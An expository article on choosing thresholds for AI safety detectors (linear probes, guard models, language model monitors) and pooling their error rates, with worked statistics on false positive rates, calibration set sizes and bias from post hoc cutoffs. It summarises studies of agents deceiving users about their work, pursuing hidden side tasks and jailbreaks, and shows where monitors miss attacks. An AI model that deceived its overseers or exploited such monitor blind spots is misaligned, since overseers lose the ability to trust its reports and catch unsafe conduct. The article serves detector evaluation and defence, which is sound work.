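# Setting thresholds for AI safety detectors and pooling their results across evaluations

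## Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector of unsafe AI behaviour scores how likely a user's request, a model's answer or the record of an AI agent's actions is to be unsafe. (An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling software tools along the way.) Someone then has to pick a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a case. Developers use the flags to block requests, halt agents or call in a person. For example, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that checks the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents after they end and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers.

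The threshold determines how many unsafe cases the detector catches and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake. Researchers measure both by running the detector on cases with known labels. Each evaluation has its own data and often its own way of setting the threshold. Long before AI safety researchers did, medical researchers faced the questions of how to set a diagnostic test's threshold well and how to combine results from evaluations that set it differently.

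### Three kinds of detector

At each of its layers, a language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to catch agents that mislead their users about the work they have done. Agents built on nine models did simulated errands in email, shopping and payment apps, and a language model judge checked their reports against the log of what had happened. The researchers then ran transcripts through a separate model with public weights, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on its activations at layer 27. A probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the run's score is the highest token score.

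A guard classifier is a language model trained to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's model team Qwen (2025), adds a middle label, "controversial", for cases that are safe under some policies and unsafe under others. Strict mode counts these cases as unsafe, like a low threshold, and loose mode counts them as safe, like a high one. In other guard models the threshold is implicit. ShieldGemma, one of six whose decision rules *DARWIN* (2026) lists, labels a prompt unsafe when the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". This is equivalent to a threshold of one half on the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two combined, which may not suit every user.

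The remaining kind is a general-purpose language model used as a monitor. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) instructed agents in some test runs to pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's task. At each step, a monitor model, Kimi K3, read the transcript so far, without the agent's private reasoning, and gave the step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these scores with those of their own probes, some of which were much larger than a linear probe.

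All these detectors can be judged with the same arithmetic.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a monitor gives each of 100 agent runs a score from 0 to 100. Twenty of the runs are unsafe and eighty are benign. With the threshold at 60, the monitor flags 16 of the unsafe runs and 8 of the benign ones.

| | Unsafe (20) | Benign (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (24) | 16 true positives | 8 false positives |
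| Not flagged (76) | 4 false negatives | 72 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe cases that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Papers also call it recall or the true positive rate (TPR). Specificity is the share of benign cases that the detector does not flag, 72 of 80, or 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that it does flag, 8 of 80, or 10%. Some papers, such as *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, instead report the false negative rate, the share of unsafe cases that the detector misses. It equals one minus sensitivity, or 20% here.

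Prevalence and precision are calculated from both columns. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are unsafe, 20% in this example. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, 16 of 24, or 67%. Precision falls as unsafe cases get rarer, even if the detector stays the same. Adding more benign runs of the same sort would not change sensitivity or FPR, because each is calculated from a single column.

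Pooling methods convert these rates to logits, or log odds. The logit of a proportion p is ln(p/(1−p)). A sensitivity of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so its logit is ln 4, or about 1.39. The specificity of 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of about 2.20. A proportion of 50% has a logit of zero. Logits have no upper or lower limit, which suits the usual statistical models. The scale also magnifies differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. This makes sense for specificity, because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of false alarms. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit, which causes problems with small datasets.

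### Moving the threshold

The same 100 runs, with the same scores, give quite different error rates at other thresholds:

| Threshold | Unsafe flagged (of 20) | Benign flagged (of 80) | Sensitivity | Specificity | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 0 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 80 | 11 | 2 | 55% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 85% |
| 60 | 16 | 8 | 80% | 90% | 10% | 67% |
| 40 | 19 | 20 | 95% | 75% | 25% | 49% |

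Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so sensitivity rises or stays the same, while specificity falls or stays the same. Each row is an operating point, meaning the sensitivity and FPR at one threshold on one dataset.

Real detectors trade sensitivity against FPR over a similar range. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, varied the FPR they allowed a lie detector from 0 to 25%, and its sensitivity rose from about 35% to 99.8%. A small increase in FPR can also raise sensitivity sharply. The *AgentDecept* probe for outright false claims caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs at an FPR of 1%, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%.

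For those last figures, Zhang and colleagues measured sensitivity per run but set the FPR per turn, on neutral turns. Runs on their benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would give an honest 16-turn run about a 15% chance of at least one. False alarms probably cluster, which would lower that chance, but reviewing every flagged run would probably still mean reviewing more than 1% of the honest ones.

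### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a detector's operating point at every possible threshold, with FPR on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above every score and the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the detector flags everything. In the example, the curve rises vertically to 30% sensitivity before the first false alarm, reaches 80% at an FPR of 10%, and then flattens out. The curve for a detector that scored cases at random would follow the diagonal.

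The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Joining the example's points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.92, so the unsafe run scores higher in roughly 92% of the 1,600 possible pairs.

Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, but values under 0.5 also occur. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One family of attacks, SAA, attaches an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-3, a detector that scores text by how improbable it is had an AUROC of 1.000 for this family. Another detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUROC of 0.090 because it scored nearly all the attacks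 below ordinary prompts.

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks examples. Squaring every score on a scale of 0 to 100 would leave it unchanged, but a threshold of 60 would then flag almost everything. AUROC also includes parts of the ROC curve where nobody would run a detector, such as an FPR of 50%. The detector with the higher AUROC can therefore perform worse at the FPR used in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues compared a detector called MTK with a linear probe on Llama-3, averaging over twelve attack families. MTK had the higher AUROC (0.962 against 0.938) and caught more attacks at a nominal FPR of 5% (74.2% against 68.3%). At a nominal FPR of 1%, however, the probe caught 41.6% of attacks and MTK caught 17.4%.

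*Telling FIBS* reports a milder example of this. On the SHADE-Arena test of hidden side tasks, the best probe and the best text monitor had similar AUROCs, 98.7% and 97.7%. But with both thresholds set at an FPR of 1%, one probe on the largest Qwen agent flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the unsafe steps than the Kimi K3 monitor did. Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the test data itself.

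A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at the threshold in use. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on SAA attacks but caught only 11.4% of them at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of benign prompts. A lower threshold that flagged 7.6% of benign prompts caught all the attacks, because their scores were clustered just below the first threshold. The 500 attack prompts shared one underlying request, which may have tightened the cluster, but this does not explain the low detection rate, because MTK caught only 11.2% of 850 prompts with different requests.

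### Why researchers pool evaluations

Most single tests of detectors include few positive cases. The *AgentDecept* figures for false claims are based on 37 deceptive runs, all by Gemini models. Sensitivity was 56.8% (21 of 37), with a 95% Wilson interval of about 41% to 71%. The test also covers little besides false claims. When Zhang and colleagues broadened the target to include concealment and evasive wording, the number of positive runs rose only from 37 to 39, so the result provides almost no evidence about how well probes catch an agent that leaves something out.

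A larger dataset does not automatically fix this. The SHADE-Arena test in *Telling FIBS* contains 700 episodes with many steps each, but they come from only 14 scenarios, so a monitor that has trouble with one scenario will have trouble in about 50 episodes. Combining evaluations from different teams, with different scenarios and monitored models, adds variety that one team can hardly produce alone.

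Reliable labels are scarce too, at least for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, because the label depends on what a model believes and wants. A model that lies after being prompted to act as a liar may only be role-playing. Pooling evaluations adds cases but doesn't correct their labels, and if several evaluations produce lies in the same doubtful way, the pooled result will look more reliable than it is.

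People who use the results want a single statement, because a developer has to decide whether to deploy a detector and an auditor has to say whether it is good enough. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compared guard models in partnership with NVIDIA and used the average F1 score over three datasets as its headline number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it depends on prevalence, as precision does, and ignores true negatives. Readers therefore cannot calculate from an average F1 what share of benign requests a guard model would block. Further down, Artificial Analysis also reports sensitivity and specificity, which are the figures worth combining.

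### Different points on different curves

Averaging those figures directly gives a misleading result even when the teams test the same detector on the same data. Suppose two teams test the monitor from the example on the same 100 runs, one with the threshold at 80 and the other at 40. Their results average to a sensitivity of 75% and an FPR of about 14%. But at a threshold of 60, the monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and an FPR of 10%, which is better on both counts, so the average makes the monitor look worse than it is. This happens because the ROC curve bows upward, so the midpoint between two points on it lies below the curve.

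Published evaluations set thresholds in different ways. *AgentDecept* reports results at thresholds that flag 1%, 2% and 5% of neutral turns, and *Telling FIBS* uses one that flags 1% of benign steps. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports sensitivity at the default probability threshold of 0.5 and leaves the trade-off at strict false positive rates to future work. Some evaluations give no operating point. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) criticizes published tests of jailbreak detectors for often tuning the threshold separately for each dataset and not disclosing the result. Goehausen and Sousa developed the detector that their paper evaluates, so they have an interest in the comparison with other tests, but their criticism is easy to check against other papers.

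A detector's curve can also vary with the attack family, not just the point chosen on it. On Llama-2, with one threshold and one set of benign prompts, MTK's sensitivity ranged from 3.4% for one attack family to 96.3% for another. If two teams had each tested one of those families, they would have seemed to be testing unrelated detectors. A gap between two published sensitivities can come from the threshold, the data, the monitored model or the detector, and readers cannot tell which from the two numbers alone.

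Statisticians developed methods for this situation in the meta-analysis of medical tests, where hospitals try the same test on different patients and with different cutoffs. The bivariate method models the logits of sensitivity and specificity, which can be correlated across studies. Hierarchical methods more generally separate variation between studies from chance error within each study. Searches of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no published bivariate or hierarchical meta-analysis of AI safety detectors.

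The closest related work is on software that looks for lies in what people say and write. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 classification models tested on 97 datasets and found an accuracy of 74.4%, with a 95% interval from 71.2% to 77.4% and substantial variation between results. Class balance and the evaluation procedure were among the factors that affected accuracy more than model complexity did. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is a poor measure to pool for a safety monitor. In the example above, accuracy is 88% at a threshold of 60 and 89% at a threshold of 80, although the monitor misses 4 unsafe runs at the first threshold and 9 at the second. A monitor that never flagged anything would still be 80% accurate.

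## Setting the threshold before the test

A developer can fix a detector's threshold before anyone looks at the test labels, which avoids the inflated results that come from tuning it on the test data. The rules for choosing a threshold require different information. Fixing the false positive rate requires only benign examples, and fixing the sensitivity requires unsafe ones. Minimizing expected loss requires both, plus estimates of prevalence and of how harmful each type of error is. Keeping a default threshold of 0.5 or accepting a language model monitor's yes-or-no answer requires no data.

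### A fixed false positive rate

Under the quantile rule, the developer scores a calibration set of benign cases, kept separate from the training and test data, and sets the threshold so that the share of these cases scoring above it equals the target FPR. For a target of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the benign scores.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, applied this rule to seven monitors, including four guard models and two probes. The calibration set was 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Karne first removed conversations marked as toxic, duplicates, and anything that overlapped with the probes' training data.

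The rule requires no unsafe examples, which are scarce. It also lets a manager check whether reviewers can handle the false alarms. At an FPR of 1%, a service with 50,000 harmless requests a day will have about 500. Finally, the rule holds different detectors to the same FPR, so their sensitivities can be compared.

However, the rule does not control sensitivity. Karne wrote harmful requests in blunter and softer versions and found 344 that the protected model, Gemma-4-31B, refused in the blunter version but answered in the softer one. The guard model Qwen3Guard let all 344 through at a target FPR of 0.1%, 245 at 1% and 85 at 10%. Another guard model, WildGuard, let through 298, 177 and 39 at the same targets. A developer who adopts a 1% target because other papers use it also accepts the resulting miss rate, perhaps without checking it.

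The calibration set has to contain only harmless requests. If 0.5% of it is unsafe requests that the detector scores highly, a threshold that flags 1% of the set flags only about 0.5% of the harmless requests, and the detector misses more unsafe requests than necessary. If the target is to flag 0.1%, ten such requests in a set of 10,000 could determine the threshold by themselves.

The prompts used to set the threshold also have to resemble the traffic the detector will see. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a probe whose threshold was set on harmless but alarming-sounding prompts flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Updates to the monitored model can also change the error rates, as *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found for a threshold set at a 5% false positive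 rate.

### How many benign examples a target needs

Even with representative data, a small calibration set gives only a rough threshold. Suppose the n benign scores are independent, there are no ties, and the detector flags scores above the k-th largest. It then flags k−1 of the n calibration cases. Its true FPR, the share of all such benign cases it would flag, follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution with mean k/(n+1).

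The Beta distribution follows from replacing each score with the share of all benign cases that would score higher. For a randomly drawn benign case, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The k-th largest score has the k-th smallest share, and the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers has exactly this Beta distribution. The result doesn't depend on how the original scores are distributed, so the formula applies to probes, guard models and language model monitors alike.

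If a team sets a threshold using 200 benign examples and a target FPR of 5%, ten examples score above the threshold, so k is 11 and the true FPR follows Beta(11, 190). In 95% of calibration sets, the true FPR will lie between about 3% and 9%. With a target of 1%, two examples score above the threshold, k is 3, and the range is about 0.3% to 3.6%. A team targeting 1% could therefore have more than three times as many false alarms as it planned for.

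The true rate is also more likely to be above the target than below it. In the second case, it has a 68% probability of exceeding 1%. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each so that no more than 5% of the benign cases exceeded it. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Setting the threshold by cross-validation did no better.

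Their solution is to choose a threshold whose true FPR exceeds the target α with a probability of at most δ. For a threshold at the k-th largest score, this probability is

P(true FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1−α)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to k−1.

With 200 examples, a 5% target and δ = 5%, the detector can flag at most four calibration cases instead of ten. This stricter limit gives the developer more confidence but makes the detector less sensitive.

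The strictest threshold available under this method is the highest benign score. With n benign examples, the probability that the false-positive rate at that threshold exceeds the target α is (1−α)^n. Keeping this probability at or below δ requires n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−α). For 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 59 benign examples for a 5% target, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. At these minimum sizes, the detector must flag none of the benign calibration examples, which will probably reduce its sensitivity.

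| Benign examples | Target FPR | Examples flagged | True FPR (95% range) | Most that may be flagged for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 2.8% to 9.0% | 4 |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.3% to 3.6% | too few examples |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.55% to 1.8% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.82% to 1.2% | 83 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.055% to 0.18% | 4 |

How close the true false positive rate (FPR) is to the target depends mostly on how many benign examples score above the threshold. With ten, the true FPR can be anywhere from about half to almost twice the target. With a hundred, it is usually within about 20% of the target. Karne's 10,000 prompts are therefore enough for a 1% target, but the results at 0.1% depend on only ten prompts. Getting within 20% of a 0.1% target would take about 100,000 benign examples. A set of 200 is too small for that target, because even a threshold at the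 highest benign score has an average true FPR of 0.5%.

Many papers set their thresholds with conformal prediction, a family of methods that uses the same ranking of calibration scores. Its usual guarantee is weaker than Tong and colleagues' because it holds only on average over calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests roughly 1,000 calibration points, but its example uses a 10% target error rate, where the true rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. That guideline doesn't carry over to a 1% target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the true error rate as α(1−α)/(n+2), for a target α and n calibration points, so the typical deviation from the target, as a fraction of the target, is roughly 1/√(αn). Cutting the target from 10% to 1% therefore requires ten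 times as many calibration points for the same relative precision.

All these figures assume that the examples are independent. A thousand turns from 60 agent runs give less information than a thousand turns from separate runs, and may give little more than 60 independent examples would if the turns within a run have similar scores. Tong and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their method.

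### A fixed sensitivity

A developer who worries more about misses can fix the sensitivity instead, setting the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 95% of known unsafe cases. This leaves the FPR uncontrolled, and it can be very high. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue behaviour by agents, included a detector based on fixed patterns that caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the benign ones. Only 9% of the flagged cases were rogue, compared with about 8% of all test cases, so a flagged case was barely more likely to be rogue than one picked at random.

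The same Beta formula applies when the threshold is set on unsafe examples instead of benign ones, but developers usually have far fewer unsafe examples. Suppose a developer has 20 unsafe runs and puts the threshold at the second-lowest score, so the detector flags 19 of them. The measured sensitivity is 95%, but the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 75% to 99%. The unsafe examples must also resemble the behaviour the developer fears, and no one can collect examples of an attack that does not exist yet.

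*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) tests a way to set a threshold when labels are scarce. Its detectors are meant to flag cases where the measurements of an outcome look good only because something has tampered with them. The researchers fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores of all cases with good measurements, treated the lower curve as the tampered cases, and set the threshold to let 5% of those through. With two probes, 3.8% and 3.5% actually got through. The researchers warn that the method may be harder to apply to real data, where each group could form several clusters.

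Researchers can also report results at a fixed sensitivity. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors from safe data alone and reported both the FPR at 95% sensitivity and the sensitivity at a 5% FPR. Someone deploying such a detector could use safe data to set the threshold for a 5% FPR, but setting it for 95% sensitivity requires labelled unsafe cases, which these detectors are meant to do without.

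### Weighing the two errors

The fixed-FPR and fixed-sensitivity rules each ignore one kind of error. A developer who can estimate what both cost can minimize the expected cost per case at threshold t:

C(t) = π · c_miss · (1 − sensitivity(t)) + (1 − π) · c_alarm · FPR(t)

Here π is the prevalence in deployment, c_miss is the cost of missing an unsafe case, and c_alarm is the cost of flagging a benign one. The two costs affect the choice of threshold only through their ratio. The calibration data does not need to have the same prevalence as deployment, because sensitivity and FPR are each calculated within one class.

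Suppose a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. For the monitor with the 100 example runs in the previous section, the expected cost per 1,000 cases, in units of one false alarm, would be:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | FPR | Cost at 0.1% prevalence | Cost at 1% | Cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30% | 0% | **35** | 350 | 3,500 |
| 80 | 55% | 2.5% | 47 | 250 | 2,273 |
| 60 | 80% | 10% | 110 | **199** | 1,090 |
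| 40 | 95% | 25% | 252 | 273 | **475** |

The best of these thresholds falls from 90 to 60 to 40 as unsafe cases become more common. This dependence on prevalence is the rule's main weakness in AI safety, where a developer may not know how common deceptive or sabotaging behaviour is to within a factor of ten. The harm from a missed case can be just as hard to estimate. Still, writing these estimates down lets other people dispute them, which is harder when someone has simply picked 1%.

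*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a version of this rule. It chooses the threshold that minimizes a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights are 5 for misses, 2 for false alarms on hard negatives (benign examples that are difficult to tell from harmful ones), and 50 for other false alarms. The formula has no separate term for prevalence, so the weights have to account for both prevalence and how bad each error is. With one dataset of unsafe cases and one of ordinary benign ones, weights of 5 and 50 would mean that a miss is about 10 times as bad as a false alarm at 1% prevalence, and about 100 times as bad at 0.1%.

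If a detector's scores are well-calibrated probabilities, so that 20% of the cases scoring 0.2 are unsafe, then flagging every case whose score exceeds c_alarm/(c_alarm + c_miss) minimizes expected loss, where c_alarm and c_miss are the losses from a false alarm and a miss. This threshold equals the default of 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1/51, or about 2%.

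The default threshold of 0.5 has some appeal because it needs no calibration data and leaves no room for tuning. But developers often train probes on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, as Karne did with 3,000 prompts. If the probe is well calibrated on that mix, a score of 0.5 means the evidence favours neither class. In traffic where 1% of cases are unsafe, a case with that score has only a 1% chance of being unsafe. Evaluations that use the default, such as *Beyond Liars' Bench*, measure the detector at a threshold that nobody chose for its error rates.

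### A monitor's own yes or no

A language model instructed to answer yes or no needs no numerical threshold. The developer describes in words what counts as unsafe, and the model applies the description. In *StepShield*, a language model judge of this kind caught 95.4% of the rogue cases with an FPR of 5.6%. Rogue cases made up 8.1% of the test set, so about 60% of the judge's flags were correct. If only 0.5% of cases were rogue, about 8% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates, and the developer would have no threshold to raise to reduce the false positives. Rewording the prompt might lower the FPR, but the effect on sensitivity would be hard to predict.

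Guard models also come with built-in verdicts. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) measured false alarms on five datasets of mathematics, programming, science questions and general instructions, and Llama Guard 3 flagged an average of 0.06% of the requests. If its rate on real traffic were close to this, a developer who could tolerate 1% would probably be giving up sensitivity unnecessarily by relying on the built-in verdict. But these datasets are easy, so the rate on real traffic may be higher.

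One can often get a score from such a model. Karne used the probability that each guard model assigned to the verdict "unsafe" as its score, then applied the quantile rule. This worked badly for gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before it answers. After this reasoning, it gives its verdict with near certainty, so its scores cluster near 1. The threshold for a 1% FPR was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and numerical noise decided some of the verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of requests got a different verdict from one run to the next, so Karne took a majority vote over three runs. Because so many scores were almost tied, a target FPR of 10% produced an actual FPR of 7.2%.

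Another option is to ask the monitor for a grade. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, had GPT-5.5 Pro grade from 0 to 10 how confident it was that a model was lying, and counted grades of 8 or more as lies. They chose this cutoff by judgement, without tuning it on validation data. Whole-number grades allow only a few operating points, so a target such as 1% may well fall between two of them.

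### Matching the unit to the promise

A threshold set in advance on separate data can still be wrong if the calibration counts something different from what the deployed detector flags. An early and influential deception probe had this problem.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's activations to distinguish between paired copies of factual statements, where one copy came after an instruction to be honest and the other after an instruction to be deceptive. They set the threshold to give a 1% FPR on chat data unrelated to deception, and reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

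In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published a replication. They could reproduce the original paper's reported performance only by following its released code, which differed from the paper's description. The paper describes scoring each response by the average of its token scores and setting the threshold to flag 1% of benign responses. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the calibration responses. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, sensitivity on the roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

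Since the correction lowered sensitivity, the correct threshold must be higher, and the original one must have flagged more than 1% of the benign responses. This is surprising because averages vary less than single tokens do, which by itself would make the 99th percentile of token scores higher than that of response averages. Differences in length could explain it. For example, 95 benign responses might have 200 tokens each and low scores, while five have 10 tokens each and high scores. The short responses contribute only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, or 0.3%, so the 99th percentile of the pooled tokens falls among the low scores. A threshold set there flags all five short responses, so the FPR is at least 5%.

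The error did not affect how well the probe ranked responses, so AUROC would not have revealed it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) later found weaknesses in the ranking as well. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, they trained a probe with the same default instructions on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and its average AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689.

The detector must score the same unit that the developer's promised FPR covers. If reviewers read whole agent runs, the calibration set should consist of whole benign runs, each reduced to one score the same way as in deployment. Zhang and colleagues set their FPR per turn. If turns were independent, they would have needed a per-turn FPR of about 0.06% to keep false alarms at 1% of 16-turn runs. Calibrating on runs avoids the independence assumption, but the sample size is then the number of runs, so a 1% target with 95% confidence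 requires at least 299 benign runs.

The same applies to combinations of detectors. When Karne paired monitors that each had an FPR of 1% and flagged a request if either did, the pairs flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% of the benign prompts. The best pair let through 108 of the 344 softly worded requests, compared with 153 for the best single monitor. But after Karne reset the thresholds so that each pair as a whole flagged no more than 1% of benign prompts, none of the pairs using this rule did better than the best single monitor.

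## Choosing the cutoff on the test data

A researcher without calibration data can score the whole test set, look at the labels and report the cutoff that worked best. On average, this post hoc cutoff has lower error rates on the test set than on new cases.

The "best" threshold is often the one with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or sensitivity minus FPR. The index is 0 for a detector that flags unsafe and benign cases at the same rate and 1 for a perfect detector. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (1 + Youden index)/2, so the same threshold maximizes both.

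For the monitor with the 100 example runs, the index is 0.30 at a threshold of 90, 0.525 at 80, and 0.70 at both 60 and 40. The last two tie even though the monitor flags 8 benign runs at 60 and 20 at 40. Catching one more unsafe run raises the index by 0.05, so a slightly different score on one run could decide which threshold gets reported. F1 is higher at 60 (0.73) than at 40 (0.64).

Maximizing the Youden index also fixes how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. It gives the same threshold as minimizing expected cost when a miss is (1−π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, where π is the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a miss is treated as 99 times as bad. A researcher who maximizes the index on a balanced test set may never have considered whether that ratio makes sense.

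### Why the maximum is too high

The measured index at any threshold is its true value plus a chance error that depends on which cases are in the test set. If the researcher fixed the threshold beforehand, this error averages to zero over repeated tests. But a researcher who picks the threshold with the highest measured index is more likely to choose one with a positive error.

Suppose two thresholds both have a true index of 0.70, and each measurement is equally likely to be 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one measurement is too high in three tests out of four. The larger measurement averages 0.75, although neither threshold is better than 0.70. Real thresholds that lie close together share most of their errors, which reduces the effect, but having many more of them to choose from increases it.

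If J(t) is the true index at threshold t, Ĵ(t) the measured one, and t̂ the threshold that the researcher picks, then

E[max Ĵ(t)] ≥ max J(t) ≥ E[J(t̂)].

The reported figure is, on average, at least as high as the best possible threshold would achieve. The threshold the researcher picked, t̂, performs on average no better than the best possible one, and usually worse. A detector deployed at t̂ therefore falls short of the reported figure, on average, by the sum of these two differences.

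F1 has the same problem, and its best value over all thresholds also has a minimum set by the prevalence π. A threshold below every score flags everything, which gives a sensitivity of 100%, a precision of π, and an F1 of 2π/(1+π). On a test set that is half unsafe, this is 0.67, so a researcher who searches all thresholds for the best F1 will get at least 0.67, however bad the detector is.

### A detector with no skill

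The bias is easiest to calculate for a worthless detector, whose scores have the same distribution for unsafe and benign cases. Its true Youden index is zero at every threshold. On the test data, its highest measured index is the largest amount by which the share of unsafe cases scoring above a threshold exceeds the share of benign cases scoring above it. This is the one-sided two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

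If there are no ties, its distribution does not depend on how the scores are distributed. In large samples, the probability that the best index exceeds x is approximately

P(best index > x) ≈ exp(−2x² · mn/(m+n)).

Integrating this over x from zero upwards gives a mean of about 0.63 · √((m+n)/(mn)). For 50 unsafe and 50 benign cases, the mean is about 0.125, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 56%. (The exact mean for this sample size is 0.116, which also rounds to 56%.)

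| Unsafe cases | Benign cases | Mean best Youden index | Mean apparent balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy exceeded in 5% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 60% | 69% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 57% | 64% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.125 | 56% | 62% |
| 200 | 200 | 0.06 | 53% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 51% | 53% |

Halving the bias takes four times as many cases in both classes. Adding only benign cases, which are usually easier to get, soon stops reducing the bias. With 20 unsafe cases, the mean index stays at about 0.14 even if the number of benign cases is unlimited.

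Readers can use the same formula to check a published result when they suspect that its threshold was tuned. Suppose a detector flagged 28 of 50 unsafe cases and 15 of 50 benign ones, for an index of 0.26. At a threshold fixed in advance, a detector no better than chance would score at least this high about 0.4% of the time. If the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the results, that probability rises to 3.4%. The monitor in the running example has an index of 0.70 on 20 unsafe and 80 benign runs. Even with the best threshold picked afterwards, the probability of a chance result that high is well under one in a million, so tuning alone is very unlikely to explain it. This check only tests whether a detector is better than chance, and a detector that passes can still have an inflated sensitivity.

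### Choosing the layer, the prompt and the sign as well

Researchers often have to choose more than a threshold, such as which of a model's layers a probe reads or how to word a monitor's prompt. The more options they compare on the test data, the more likely one is to score well by chance.

A researcher might also choose the score's direction after seeing the test data, for example by flagging low scores because unsafe cases turned out to have them. The best index is then the two-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, whose mean is about 0.87 · √((m+n)/(mn)). With 50 cases of each kind, a worthless detector has an apparent balanced accuracy of 59% on average, compared with 56% when the direction is fixed in advance.

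Trying several layers or prompts can inflate the result further. If ten worthless detectors have independent scores and the researcher reports the best one at its best threshold, the mean index on the same 100 cases is about 0.24, or a balanced accuracy of 62%. With thirty detectors it is about 0.28, or 64%. Scores from neighbouring layers are usually similar, so trying thirty layers inflates the result less than trying thirty independent detectors would. The best of ten independent worthless detectors, at its best threshold, would match or beat the previous example's result of 28 of 50 against 15 of 50 about 29% of the time, so that result is no longer surprising.

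Readers cannot make this correction if a paper reports only the best-performing layer, because they need to know how many layers the researchers tried.

### The size of the bias in useful tests

Most of the evidence on tests that do work comes from medicine. Ewald (2006), in *Post hoc choice of cut points introduced bias to diagnostic research*, simulated test results for ill and healthy people and compared cutoffs fixed beforehand with cutoffs fitted to each dataset. The fitted cutoffs made the test look better than it was.

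In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) simulated studies with different sample sizes, prevalences and shapes of score distribution, and chose each cutoff by the Youden index. When true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% in studies of 40 people and about 86% in studies of 200. Sample size affected the overestimation much more than the shape of the distributions did.

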